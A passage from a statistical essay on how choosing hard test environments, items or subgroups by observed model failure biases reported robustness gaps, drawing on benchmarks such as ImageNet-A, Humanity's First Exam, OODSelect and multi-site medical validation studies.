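| 34, Australia | 17 | 11.1 | 8.5 | +3.9 |
| 46, Canada | 100 | 1.2 | 6.2 | −3.3 |
| Average of all 21 | | 13.7 | 14.0 | +3.1 |

Gap-based selection would pick session 37, whose gap is more than twice the average. The new method looks good there because it narrows the gap and raises accuracy by 5.4 points. At the Canadian session, which has the smallest ERM gap, the method lowers accuracy and widens the gap by 5 points. The method's effect on the gap can differ even within a country, as it does between sessions 37 and 38.

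Shuvam and colleagues correctly point out that the gap narrows in 15 of the 21 sessions. But it narrows by an average of only 1.4 points in those sessions and widens by an average of 4.4 in the other six, so the average gap across all sessions rises slightly. The method improves the detector by about the same amount whether or not the detector has seen the test regions.

Accuracy rises on 19 of the 21 unseen sessions, so almost any choice of session would support the claim that the method makes the detector more accurate in new places. But support for the claim that it narrows the gap depends heavily on which session is chosen.

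No single session is good evidence for either claim. The gain of 5.4 points at session 37 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the loss of 3.3 points in Canada has a standard error of about 1.6 points. These standard errors are themselves rough because they come from only three seeds.

The results also show a pattern that regression to the mean would produce. The five sessions with the largest ERM gaps all have narrower gaps under the new method, by 1.6 points on average. In the seven sessions with ERM gaps below 10 points, the gap grows by an average of 1.7 points. An unlucky ERM run inflates both the ERM gap and the apparent improvement, so we would expect a similar pattern even if the method had no effect on the gap. Alternatively, the method may really help most where the shift is greatest, which is plausible because it concentrates on difficult training sessions. New ERM runs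 could help separate the two explanations.

### Tests at a single level of severity

A method's effect can also depend on how severe the shift is. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits that were either clean or slightly noisy, then tested them on digits with ten levels of added noise. They compared ERM with more than 20 methods designed for new environments.

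With a small network, two of these methods, CAD and Mixup, were nearly equal at the fourth noise level, with accuracies of 94.1% and 93.2%. Two levels higher, Mixup led by 69.2% to 58.6%. Rankings also depended on the network. At the fourth level, the method VREx beat ERM by 12 points with the small network but lost to it by 33 points with the larger ResNet-50.

These figures also involve some selection, because Li and colleagues averaged, for each method, the three models out of 20 that did best at the fourth level. Luck probably raised the fourth-level scores a little, which would make the later drops look larger. But this luck can't explain a fall from 94% to 59%, and it affects both CAD and Mixup.

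A team that always selects the largest gap will tend to test on severe shifts. At the tenth and strongest noise level, CAD did best and ERM worst, although Mixup had been ahead of CAD at the sixth. The models compared at the two levels also differ, because for the tenth-level comparison Li and colleagues picked each method's models by their accuracy at their worst level. Choosing CAD makes sense if users will meet noise that strong, but a test at the tenth level is a poor guide to the better method if they will mostly meet milder noise.

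### Which kind of shift does the damage

TableShift and WhyShift emphasize different causes of performance gaps. TableShift found that gaps tended to be larger where the proportion of positive outcomes had changed more (*label shift*), while WhyShift stresses changes in the relationship between features and outcome. Performance influenced which settings were chosen for both benchmarks, so this selection could have affected both findings. The following argument about how this could happen is inferred from arithmetic and has not been tested.

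Suppose label shift and a changed relationship each lower a model's score by 2 points at an average hospital. The loss from label shift varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the loss from a changed relationship with a standard deviation of 3. If the losses are independent and normally distributed, the gap at the worst of ten hospitals averages 8.9 points, of which 6.4 come from the changed relationship and 2.5 from label shift. A researcher who studied only the worst hospitals would conclude that changed relationships cause most of the loss, although the two causes matter equally at a typical hospital. If label shift varied more, the researcher would conclude the opposite.

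The measure used for selection can also favour one cause of the performance gap. For example, a model that predicts that no patient will be readmitted is 90% accurate where 10% of patients return and 75% accurate where 25% do. A team searching for drops in accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues did, will tend to find groups like the second, where outcomes are more evenly balanced.

Relative regret, the measure Liu and colleagues used when they set demographic groups aside, could be zero in this example. If the features don't help predict who will return, a model trained on local patients would make the same predictions as one trained elsewhere. Relative regret is high only when a local model makes better predictions, which often means that the relationship between features and outcome has changed. So each benchmark's selection measure would bias its results toward the finding its builders reported.

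The two findings may also disagree less than they seem to. In the readmission example, patients with the same features become more likely to return. Someone comparing readmission rates would call this label shift. DISDE, the method WhyShift uses to explain performance drops, would attribute all 15 points to a changed relationship between features and readmission.

Selecting splits by gap can't create an association between gap size and label shift if the candidate splits show none. It can make a real association look stronger or weaker, for example by excluding splits with a lot of label shift and no gap. The association Gardner and colleagues found is therefore probably safer than a claim about what causes most performance drops, though 15 tasks is a small sample for judging its strength.

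In 317 of WhyShift's 600 pairs of census locations, XGBoost lost 5 points or less. Applying DISDE to those pairs as well would show whether small drops have the same causes as large ones.

### Which model is more robust

Benchmark builders can also select individual test items because a reference model failed on them. This penalizes the reference model and any model that makes similar mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20% of a large set of images wrong. The first and second share errors on 12% of the set. The third is closely related to the first, so those two share errors on 18%. If a team keeps only the images that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0%, the second 40% and the third 10%, even though all three are equally accurate on the full set.

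ImageNet-A is an early example from image classification. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and selected clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and 80 after the final selection.

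The two reference networks score zero by construction, so their scores can't be used to compare them with other models. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks that were not used in the filtering. One of these, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of the images correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. If DenseNet-121's mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, filtering would hardly have lowered its accuracy. The result is therefore strong evidence that the networks of the time shared weaknesses, especially as people could classify about 90% of the images.

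ImageNet-A doesn't show how often the networks failed, since its 80 dragonfly photographs, for example, are about one in a thousand of those downloaded. A drop of 90 points on ImageNet-A and a drop of 12 on ImageNet-V2 measure different things, because Hendrycks and colleagues were looking for failures, while Recht and colleagues were trying to match the original images.

### The reference models behind Humanity's First Exam

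*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a current test for language models, uses a milder version of this rule. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built from one seed question. A seed question qualified only if five models, trying it four times each, made at least one error. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

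One error in 20 tries is an easy requirement to meet. A question that all five models answer correctly 98% of the time still has a 33% chance of qualifying, and at 99.5% the chance is about 10%. So the rule mainly removes questions that every model answers almost perfectly, whereas the ImageNet-A rule kept only those that the reference networks got completely wrong.

Kelly and colleagues name the five models, say that they filtered the questions in May and June 2026, and explain that they wanted to leave out tasks that models had already mastered. Using models from three companies also keeps the exam from depending on the weaknesses of one company's models. But reviewers narrowed the selection further by keeping only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

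The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four questions in a family. This supports the paper's main claim, that a high score on single tries can hide unreliable performance on simple tasks. The selection doesn't undermine that claim much, because both figures come from the same questions.

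The choice of test questions matters when people apply the figures to everyday use. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries, and applies this to people checking a tax calculation. But the figure refers to families of questions in the exam, each of which began with a question that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so the rate for easy questions in general is probably lower.

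Confidence intervals don't cover the difference between the selected families and the questions that people normally ask. Kelly and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling whole families 10,000 times, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. That is a sensible way to allow for the similarity of questions within a family, but it measures only the uncertainty about families selected like these.

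Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share also depends on the mix of questions. Questions with images make up 58% of the exam, and the questions were selected partly based on the five models' failures. Error rates within each category would be less sensitive to the mix, although selection affects those too.

The ranking of models is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and its GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas finds it notable that a rival won on Google's own exam. But two of the five reference models came from Google and only one from OpenAI, so mistakes by Google's models had twice as many chances as OpenAI's to end up in the exam. If newer models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, this would favour OpenAI slightly.

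The effect may be tiny, since the leading models are much newer than the reference models, and OpenAI's may simply be more reliable. Kelly and colleagues could check by ranking the models separately on the questions each reference model failed. If the order stayed the same, the choice of reference models probably wouldn't explain it.

### Wrong answer keys and moving targets

Selecting items because a model fails them also picks up faulty items. Suppose 2% of the questions in a pool have a wrong answer key, and a reference model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly but always disagrees with the wrong keys. Then 17% of the questions it is marked wrong on have wrong keys. This share rises as the reference model improves, reaching 51% if it answers 98% of the sound questions correctly.

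*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 107 that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, all twelve models chose to assess the patient and summon help first, while the answer key lists checking the pulse. The study suggests reviewing questions like these, where the models agree with one another and disagree with the key, but doesn't call them confirmed errors because no clinician had judged them independently.

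Humanity's Last Exam probably has this problem on a larger scale. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions have wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) connects the errors with how the builders selected questions. Experts also spent only a few minutes reviewing each question, which probably contributed. When two strong models take such a test, part of the difference between their scores may come from how often each happens to match a wrong answer in the key.

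A safer approach is to establish that a question is fair without looking at how models do on it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which introduces a set of 2,876 questions about images, argues that a benchmark of human-level vision should confirm, independently of model performance, that people can solve the tasks. It also checks answers and removes ambiguous questions, so a low score is less likely to come from a faulty question.

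Replacing questions as models improve can also hide their progress. Google is running a public competition until December 15, 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas expects winning entries to shape future versions of Humanity's First Exam. Those versions would have newer reference models. If new questions that models fail replace ones they have learned to answer, scores could stay level from one version to the next even as models become more reliable. To measure progress, Google would have to keep testing new models on the old questions too.

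## When is it right to choose hard environments on purpose?

A health authority that plans to use one model in all ten of its hospitals has good reason to look for the hospital where the model does worst. If it tests the model in all ten and states that the accuracy it reports is the lowest of the ten, readers know what the figure means.

### Arguments for selection

A benchmark needs room for improvement. Suppose ERM gets 90% right in a new environment and no method could get more than 90.5%. For a gain that small to be twice its standard error, a team testing two models on separate samples would need about 28,000 independent cases for each. If accuracy could rise from 80% to 90%, about 100 cases for each would be enough. This is a good reason to require a substantial drop in performance, as WILDS did.

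But this argument supports choosing environments where improvement is possible, and a large gap doesn't guarantee that. The disparities in the stop-and-frisk records were large, and local training didn't reduce them. A gain in a hard environment may also be much bigger than the usual gain. For example, a method that adds 10 points at one hospital out of ten and nothing at the others adds 1 point on average.

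People who study safety choose hard environments for a different reason, which is that one confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model works everywhere. If the failure could kill someone, average performance doesn't matter. I think this is right, but a decision about deployment usually also depends on how common the failure is and whether users can avoid it. The health authority, for example, might keep the model out of the hospital where it performs worst and use it in the other nine.

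An average can also hide a group for whom the model barely works. If a model is 92% accurate for 95% of patients and 50% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 89.9%. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on average and miss untreated patients.

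If the groups are known, evaluators can avoid selecting one by reporting results for all of them. Selection is harder to avoid when the groups haven't been recorded, because evaluators then have to search for them.

### Average and worst-case targets

Let *a_e* be a model's true accuracy in environment *e*, let *Q* be the distribution of environments it will meet, and let *S* be a stated list of environments. The two targets are

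- average performance, E_{*e*∼*Q*}[*a_e*], and
- worst-case performance, min_{*e*∈*S*} *a_e*.

Average accuracy depends on how often each environment occurs, while worst-case accuracy depends only on which environments are in *S*. Accuracy on an environment drawn at random from *Q* is an unbiased estimate of the average. Accuracy on the hardest environment in *S* equals the worst case if the team measures it without error, but it barely constrains the average. If a model's accuracy is 70% at the worst of ten hospitals, its average over the ten could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

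*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a target between these two, the share of environments in which the error exceeds a threshold. This is often closer to what a regulator would want to know. However, a small sample can leave this share very uncertain. If a team draws ten hospitals at random and the error stays within the threshold at all ten, it could still exceed the threshold at up to 26% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence.

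### Why worst-group scores come out too low

Even when a team wants the worst case, the lowest measured accuracy tends to be too low, and the largest measured gap too large, because the team uses the same test cases to pick the group and to score it. Dividing a test set into more groups makes this worse, because more groups can score low by chance and each has fewer cases to average out the noise. The table assumes 5,000 independent test cases and a true accuracy of 85% in every group.

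| Groups | Cases per group | Expected worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 83.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 82.5% |
| 20 | 250 | 80.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 76.5% |

The bias nearly disappears when one group is clearly worse than the others and has enough cases. If nine groups have a true accuracy of 85% and the tenth has 75%, with 500 cases each, the tenth will almost always have the lowest score, so luck hardly affects which group is chosen.

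This bias can therefore reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A is 80% accurate in all ten groups, while model B is 85% accurate in nine and 75% accurate in the tenth. A's true worst-group accuracy is 5 points higher. With 50 cases per group, however, A's measured worst-group accuracy averages 71.0% and B's averages 73.2%, because any of A's ten groups can score lowest by chance, while B's lowest score usually comes from its tenth group. With 500 cases per group, the averages are 77.2% for A and 75.0% for B, which is the correct order.

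### The worst of a few environments

A second error runs in the opposite direction, because a team that has measured only a few environments has probably not found the worst one. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* that the largest of *N* errors spread uniformly between *a* and *b* averages (*a* + *bN*)/(*N* + 1). If error rates range from 10% to 40% and a team tests four environments, the worst it sees will average 34%, 6 points better than the true worst.

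They propose the *worst+gap measure* to compensate. It uses the error rates from leave-one-environment-out:

worst error + (worst error − best error) / (*N* − 2).

The worst+gap measure adds a model's worst error to the gap between its worst and best errors, and the model with the lowest total is selected. The gap term matters because the worst error alone can favour a model that relies on a shortcut. Hwang and colleagues give the example of coloured handwritten digits, where a model that relies on colour is 90%, 85% and 80% accurate in the three available environments, and a model that relies on the shape of the digit is 75% accurate in all three. The colour model has the lower worst error, at 20% compared with 25%. Its worst+gap total is 30%, though, compared with 25% for the shape model, so the measure selects the model that will keep working when the colours change. A model that guesses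 has no gap, but its worst error of 50% still gives it the highest total of the three.

One theorem behind the measure assumes that errors are uniformly distributed and that the world has far more environments than the sample. The other assumes that the observed extremes approach the true ones as *N* grows. Both assume a fixed model, although leave-one-environment-out trains a new model for each held-out environment. The uniform case doesn't directly yield the weight 1/(*N* − 2). In the example with four environments, the measure would average 43%, but the true worst error is 40%. Dividing by *N* − 1 instead would give an average of exactly 40%.

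Noise also enters the formula twice, through the worst error and through the gap. With four environments of 500 patients each, all with a true error of 15%, the measure would average 18.3%.

Hwang and colleagues tested the measure on five datasets, which they modified so that they could calculate the true worst error. Worst+gap tracked this error better than the average did. On one version of the coloured digits, ERM looked about as good as the best algorithm when judged by the average, but its true worst error was much higher. This is useful evidence for anyone who wants to estimate worst-case performance. But because Hwang and colleagues define true performance as the worst case, the experiments give no reason to stop using the average to estimate average performance.

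Any guarantee about worst-case performance across unseen environments requires some assumption linking them to the observed ones. *Representation via Representations* (2020) proves such a guarantee by assuming that every possible environment is close to at least one that is fairly likely to appear in training. A hospital with a unique scanner might well violate this assumption.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

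A team with data from only one hospital can still ask how much worse the model might do with a different mix of patients. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) proposes a method for this. The user chooses a size, such as half of all patients, and the method looks for the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss.

The user also says what may change. *W* stands for the variables whose distribution may shift and *Z* for those whose distribution must stay fixed. Let *μ*(*W*, *Z*) be the expected loss for patients with given values of these variables, and let *h*(*W*, *Z*), between 0 and 1, be the share of such patients to include. For a subpopulation of size *q*, the worst-case loss is

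the maximum over *h* of E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) · *μ*(*W*, *Z*)] / *q*, subject to E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) | *Z*] = *q*.

The constraint takes the same share of patients at every value of *Z*, which keeps its distribution unchanged.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old, and doctors order a blood test for 60% of each age group. The model's error rate is 5% for young patients with the test and 15% for those without it. For old patients, the rates are 20% and 40%. The average error is 18.5%. If age and testing may both change, the worst half of the patients is all the old ones, with an error of 28%. If only testing may change, the worst half has the original mix of ages but fewer tests, and the error is 24.5%. The 24.5% figure is the relevant one for moving the model to a hospital with similar patients whose doctors order fewer tests.

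Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same difference with a real diagnostic model. When all the features could shift, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample. When only the ordering of tests could shift, the age distribution stayed the same.

The method selects patients by their *expected* loss. Selecting them by their actual errors would give the worst 18.5% in the example an error rate of 100%, which would be true but uninformative. To separate selection from scoring, the researcher divides the data into folds and, for each fold, uses the other folds to estimate which kinds of patient have high loss. The actual losses in the held-out fold then correct that estimate. This guards against the bias in ordinary worst-group scores, because a high loss that occurs by chance can't cause the method to select that patient.

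Reweighting can't show how a model would handle cases missing from the data, though. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records can't reliably show how a model would do in intensive care, because some events there never happen in an emergency department. Similarly, if a new hospital uses a different scanner, reweighting the old hospital's scans won't reveal any problem the new one causes.

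### Splits built to be hard

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built their own hard environments to test whether models made from smooth curves perform better on unfamiliar inputs than models made from decision trees. For each of 40 regression datasets, they cut a compact region out of the middle of the data, trained on the rest and tested inside the hole. An evolutionary search adjusted the region in a loop with learner models to make the splits progressively harder.

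The smooth model, CoGA²M, lost less performance from ID to OOD data than the tree-based LightGBM (p = 0.006). This is decent evidence that smoothness helps a model predict across a hole in the data that was chosen to be as hard as possible. The search wasn't designed to measure how either model does in a typical hole, and the low p-value doesn't extend the result to that case.

The comparison also depends on which models guided the search for hard regions. A region that is hard for decision trees isn't necessarily hard for models that fit smooth curves, so a search guided by tree models would bias the comparison against LightGBM. Using both models equally to guide the search, or a third kind unrelated to either, would be fairer. A smaller drop in performance also doesn't necessarily mean better OOD performance, because a model that starts lower has less room to fall.

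BOSS used text similarity only as a filter, and much of its difficulty came from favoring datasets with large performance drops. Dimitriadis and colleagues, however, describe it as using similarity to construct "maximally challenging" splits.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers can also select hard tests by how scores vary across many models. On many benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers take it as a sign that harmful *spurious correlations* are rare. Such correlations are shortcuts, like the chest tube, that raise accuracy on the training distribution and lower it elsewhere.

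By contrast, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse, or become much noisier, in the test environment, which is one such condition.

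In the minimal model of *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026), a classifier can use either a stable feature with correlation *γ* to the label or a shortcut whose correlation averages *ρ* in training. A feature with correlation *c* predicts the label correctly (1 + *c*)/2 of the time. ERM picks the shortcut if *ρ* exceeds *γ*. In a test environment where the shortcut's correlation is *ρ*_test, accuracy is then (*γ* − *ρ*_test)/2 lower than it would be with the stable feature.

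Suppose that in training the stable feature is right 75% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time. If the shortcut is still right 80% of the time at a new hospital, models that use it lose 10 points but still beat models that don't. A researcher would see both a performance gap and accuracy on the line. Relying on the shortcut is worse than relying on the stable feature only if the shortcut's accuracy falls below 75%. Selecting splits for a large gap therefore doesn't select for harmful shortcuts.

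Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Stanford HAI repeats their advice to prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line.

Choosing hard environments is sensible for a researcher who wants to know whether a method avoids harmful shortcuts, since a test without harmful shortcuts can't show this. But the audit can also be read as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in real changes of hospital, camera or style. If researchers kept only the benchmarks with harmful shortcuts, they would lose this evidence and would find harmful shortcuts in every benchmark because they had selected for them.

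### Searching for examples that reverse the line

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the exceptions inside existing test sets. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table of which models classified which OOD examples correctly. For a chosen subset size, it searches for the examples that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible. There are far too many subsets to check them all, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for missing the target size.

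The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the best configuration and the last 20% to calculate the published correlations. Selection and evaluation therefore used different models but the same examples.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest listed subset whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to outliers.

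| OOD test data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Size of reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, "Hospital 5" | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
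| Tumour patches, "Hospital 4" | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

(Judging by the number of patches, neither hospital is the one that WILDS uses for its final test, which has 85,054.)

A search over so many subsets could find a reversed correlation by chance, and held-out models are a much better check for this than random subsets. Random subsets of the same sizes kept correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, but nobody had searched for those. If the reversal came from luck in training particular models, it should mostly vanish in models that played no part in the selection, and for the X-rays and comments it clearly doesn't. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected examples with some families of architecture and evaluated with others. For the X-rays, the negative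 correlation was weaker but still there.

The evidence is less convincing for some of the other datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but it changes the sign from negative to positive for "Hospital 5" and the sketches. A few unusual models may be producing those two results. The correlations for the sketches and the photographs of objects are only about two standard errors from zero, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the small selection of sketches may not be informative.

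Using separate models can't rule out a problem with the examples, because every model sees the same ones. The main worry is wrong labels. A better model is *more* likely to be marked wrong on a mislabelled image, which would make the correlation negative even if no model relied on a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the most misclassified examples to show that general difficulty or label noise isn't the cause, and found correlations near zero. But many of these correlations are exactly 0.00, probably because nearly every model gets every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. At "Hospital 5", where there was some variation, the 5,000 most misclassified patches had a correlation of −0.44, about the same as the −0.43 that OODSelect achieved.

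The size of the subsets is a better answer. If a share *w* of the labels in a two-class subset is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *p* scores *w* + *p*(1 − 2*w*). That score falls as *p* rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For the 55,000 X-rays, this would mean that at least 38% of the labels in the whole test set are wrong, which is hard to believe. A reversed subset of 250 sketches could more easily contain many faulty items.

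Knowing what the selected examples have in common would also help, because researchers could then collect new ones and retest the models. The selected X-rays differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often support devices appear. For three image datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked other AI models to describe the difference. They concede that this approach didn't give consistent results. One suggestion for the object photographs was "x-ray or radiographic", although the classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

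Even the X-ray result doesn't mean that shortcuts harm 77% of patients. A correlation gives the direction of a trend across models but not its size, and the search put the examples with the opposite trend in the other 23%. In a preprint of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote "can be", which fits the evidence better.

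### What a selected hard case can support

Suppose the health authority finds that its model is 70% accurate at the worst of its ten hospitals. What it can claim depends on what else it knows:

- **The model does badly at this hospital.** The authority needs results from new patients there, and it has to check the labels.
- **Accuracy is at least 70% at all ten.** This requires results for the whole list and an allowance for noise at every hospital, including those that looked fine. It doesn't extend to an eleventh.
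- **The shift caused the failure.** This requires a mixed-to-test comparison.
- **A new method helps where ERM is weakest.** Both methods need new training runs.
- **Failures like this are common.** This requires the results from all ten hospitals, and the ten have to resemble the hospitals that the claim is about.

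## What can resampling and statistical correction repair?

In the earlier example, ten hospitals have 500 patients each, and their true gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest measured gap averages 3.9 points, of which 1.5 are noise. The other 2.4 points are a real gap, but only at the chosen hospital.

Several statistical methods can address the 1.5 points, but only one procedure in the table also addresses the 2.4 points, because it doesn't select a hospital.

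| What the team does | What it reports, on average | Corrects for noise? | Corrects for an untypical hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the largest gap | 3.9 points | No | No |
| Averages all ten gaps | 0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses on half the patients and reports the other half | 2.0 points | Yes | No |
| Shrinks the largest gap toward the average | 2.4 points | Yes | No |
| Puts a simultaneous interval around the largest gap | 3.9 points, give or take 4.5 | Widens the interval | No |
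| Compares the largest gap with randomly regrouped patients | 3.9 points, with a p-value of about 0.05 | Tests for it | No |

### Reporting every hospital

With leave-one-environment-out evaluation, the team reports all ten gaps, their average and their spread. The average gap has a standard error of √((2² + 1.6²)/10), or 0.8 points, so it would usually be within about 1.6 points of zero.

That average doesn't tell a new hospital how far its own gap might be from zero. For this, medical statisticians use a *random-effects model*, in which each hospital has its own true gap, drawn from a normal distribution, and the measured gap adds noise. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple *prediction interval* for the true effect in a new setting. Applied to gaps, it is

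average gap ± *c* × √(*t*² + SE²),

where *t* is the standard deviation of the true gaps, SE is the standard error of the average, and *c* comes from Student's distribution with *K* − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten hospitals, *c* is 2.31, and the 95% interval runs from about −5.0 to 5.0 points. The 3.9 points at the worst hospital fall inside it, so a reader can see that such a gap is not out of the ordinary. If a new hospital measures its gap on 500 patients, noise widens the range to about ±6.2 points.

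### Fourteen studies of brain haemorrhage

De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) show in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* how much the choice of a single test dataset can matter. They used records from 14 trials and hospital registries, covering 11,931 patients who had bled from a burst aneurysm in the brain. A logistic regression predicted whether each patient would have a good or bad outcome at least three months later, based on age, clinical condition, high blood pressure, the brain scan, and the aneurysm's size and position. The team left out each study in turn, refitted the model on the other 13, and tested it on the one left out.

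When the model was fitted to all the data, its c-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.77 after correction for overfitting. Across the held-out studies, it averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 in IMASH, a trial of magnesium sulphate, to 0.84 in a registry at Columbia University. The gap from 0.77 was therefore 0.03 on average but 0.25 in IMASH, where it was largest. A researcher who validated the model only on IMASH would have thought it little better than chance, while one who used only the Columbia registry would have thought it excellent.

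De Winkel and colleagues estimate that 92% of the variation in the c-statistic reflects real differences between studies rather than noise. Their 95% confidence interval for the average c-statistic is 0.70 to 0.78. Applying the formula above to their published results gives a much wider prediction interval for a new study, roughly 0.59 to 0.89.

They attribute the poor result in IMASH to its mix of patients, but their other figures make this doubtful. They calculated that the c-statistic in IMASH would be 0.78 if the model's predicted risks were correct, so the patients differed enough in predicted risk for the model to tell them apart. But the predictions had almost no relation to the patients' outcomes. The calibration slope, which should be close to 1, was 0.10. The predictors may work differently in those patients, or the trial may have recorded something differently. IMASH also had no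 data on the aneurysm's size or position, so the team imputed both. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Chicago registry lacked the same two predictors and had a c-statistic of 0.73.

The result from Leeds is much less certain. De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the model generalized poorly there because its c-statistic was 0.66 in patients who resembled those in the other studies. But Leeds had only 117 patients, and the confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.79 includes the overall average, so the model may work as well there as anywhere else.

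### Epilepsy questions at five African sites

*Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (Duta, Kariuki and colleagues, 2025) tests models that help health workers recognize epilepsy from the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has ever bitten their tongue during an episode. The data cover 5,108 people at five sites in five countries, and neurologists confirmed or ruled out epilepsy in each person.

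Models trained on a single site had a median AUROC of 0.94 at that site and 0.91 at the others. When Duta and colleagues trained on four sites and tested on the fifth, the average gap almost disappeared. The table gives the medians for each site and the gaps calculated from them.

| Held-out site | AUROC at the four training sites | AUROC at the held-out site | Gap | AUROC there of a model trained only on that site |
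|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kintampo, Ghana | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Iganga, Uganda | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Ifakara, Tanzania | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Agincourt, South Africa | 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Kilifi, Kenya | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.06 | 0.97 |

A team that chose its test site by performance gap would report a drop of 0.05 in Ghana. That result would be correct for Kintampo, but the gaps average zero across the five sites.

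Judging by the last column, most of the variation seems to come from differences in difficulty rather than shift. Kilifi's cases are easy to classify with or without local training data, and Kintampo's are harder either way. A model trained locally beats one trained without data from the site by at most 0.02. The local models had less training data, so this gap may understate the effect of shift.

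The ranking also depends on which sites are used for training and which for testing. Models trained elsewhere transferred best to Kilifi, but models trained only at Kilifi had the largest drop in performance at other sites, from 0.97 to 0.84.

AUROC can also miss some failures, because a health worker needs a threshold to decide whom to refer. Duta and colleagues found that raising the threshold improved accuracy at some sites and lowered it at others, so a model with no gap in AUROC could still lead health workers to refer the wrong people at a new site.

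*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* shows the same difference between metrics across Dutch hospitals. It held out each hospital once and found no sign that AUROC differed between them, but the hospitals differed considerably in whether the model's predicted risks were too high or too low on average. Most of that variation came from one small hospital, where the result may have been partly noise.

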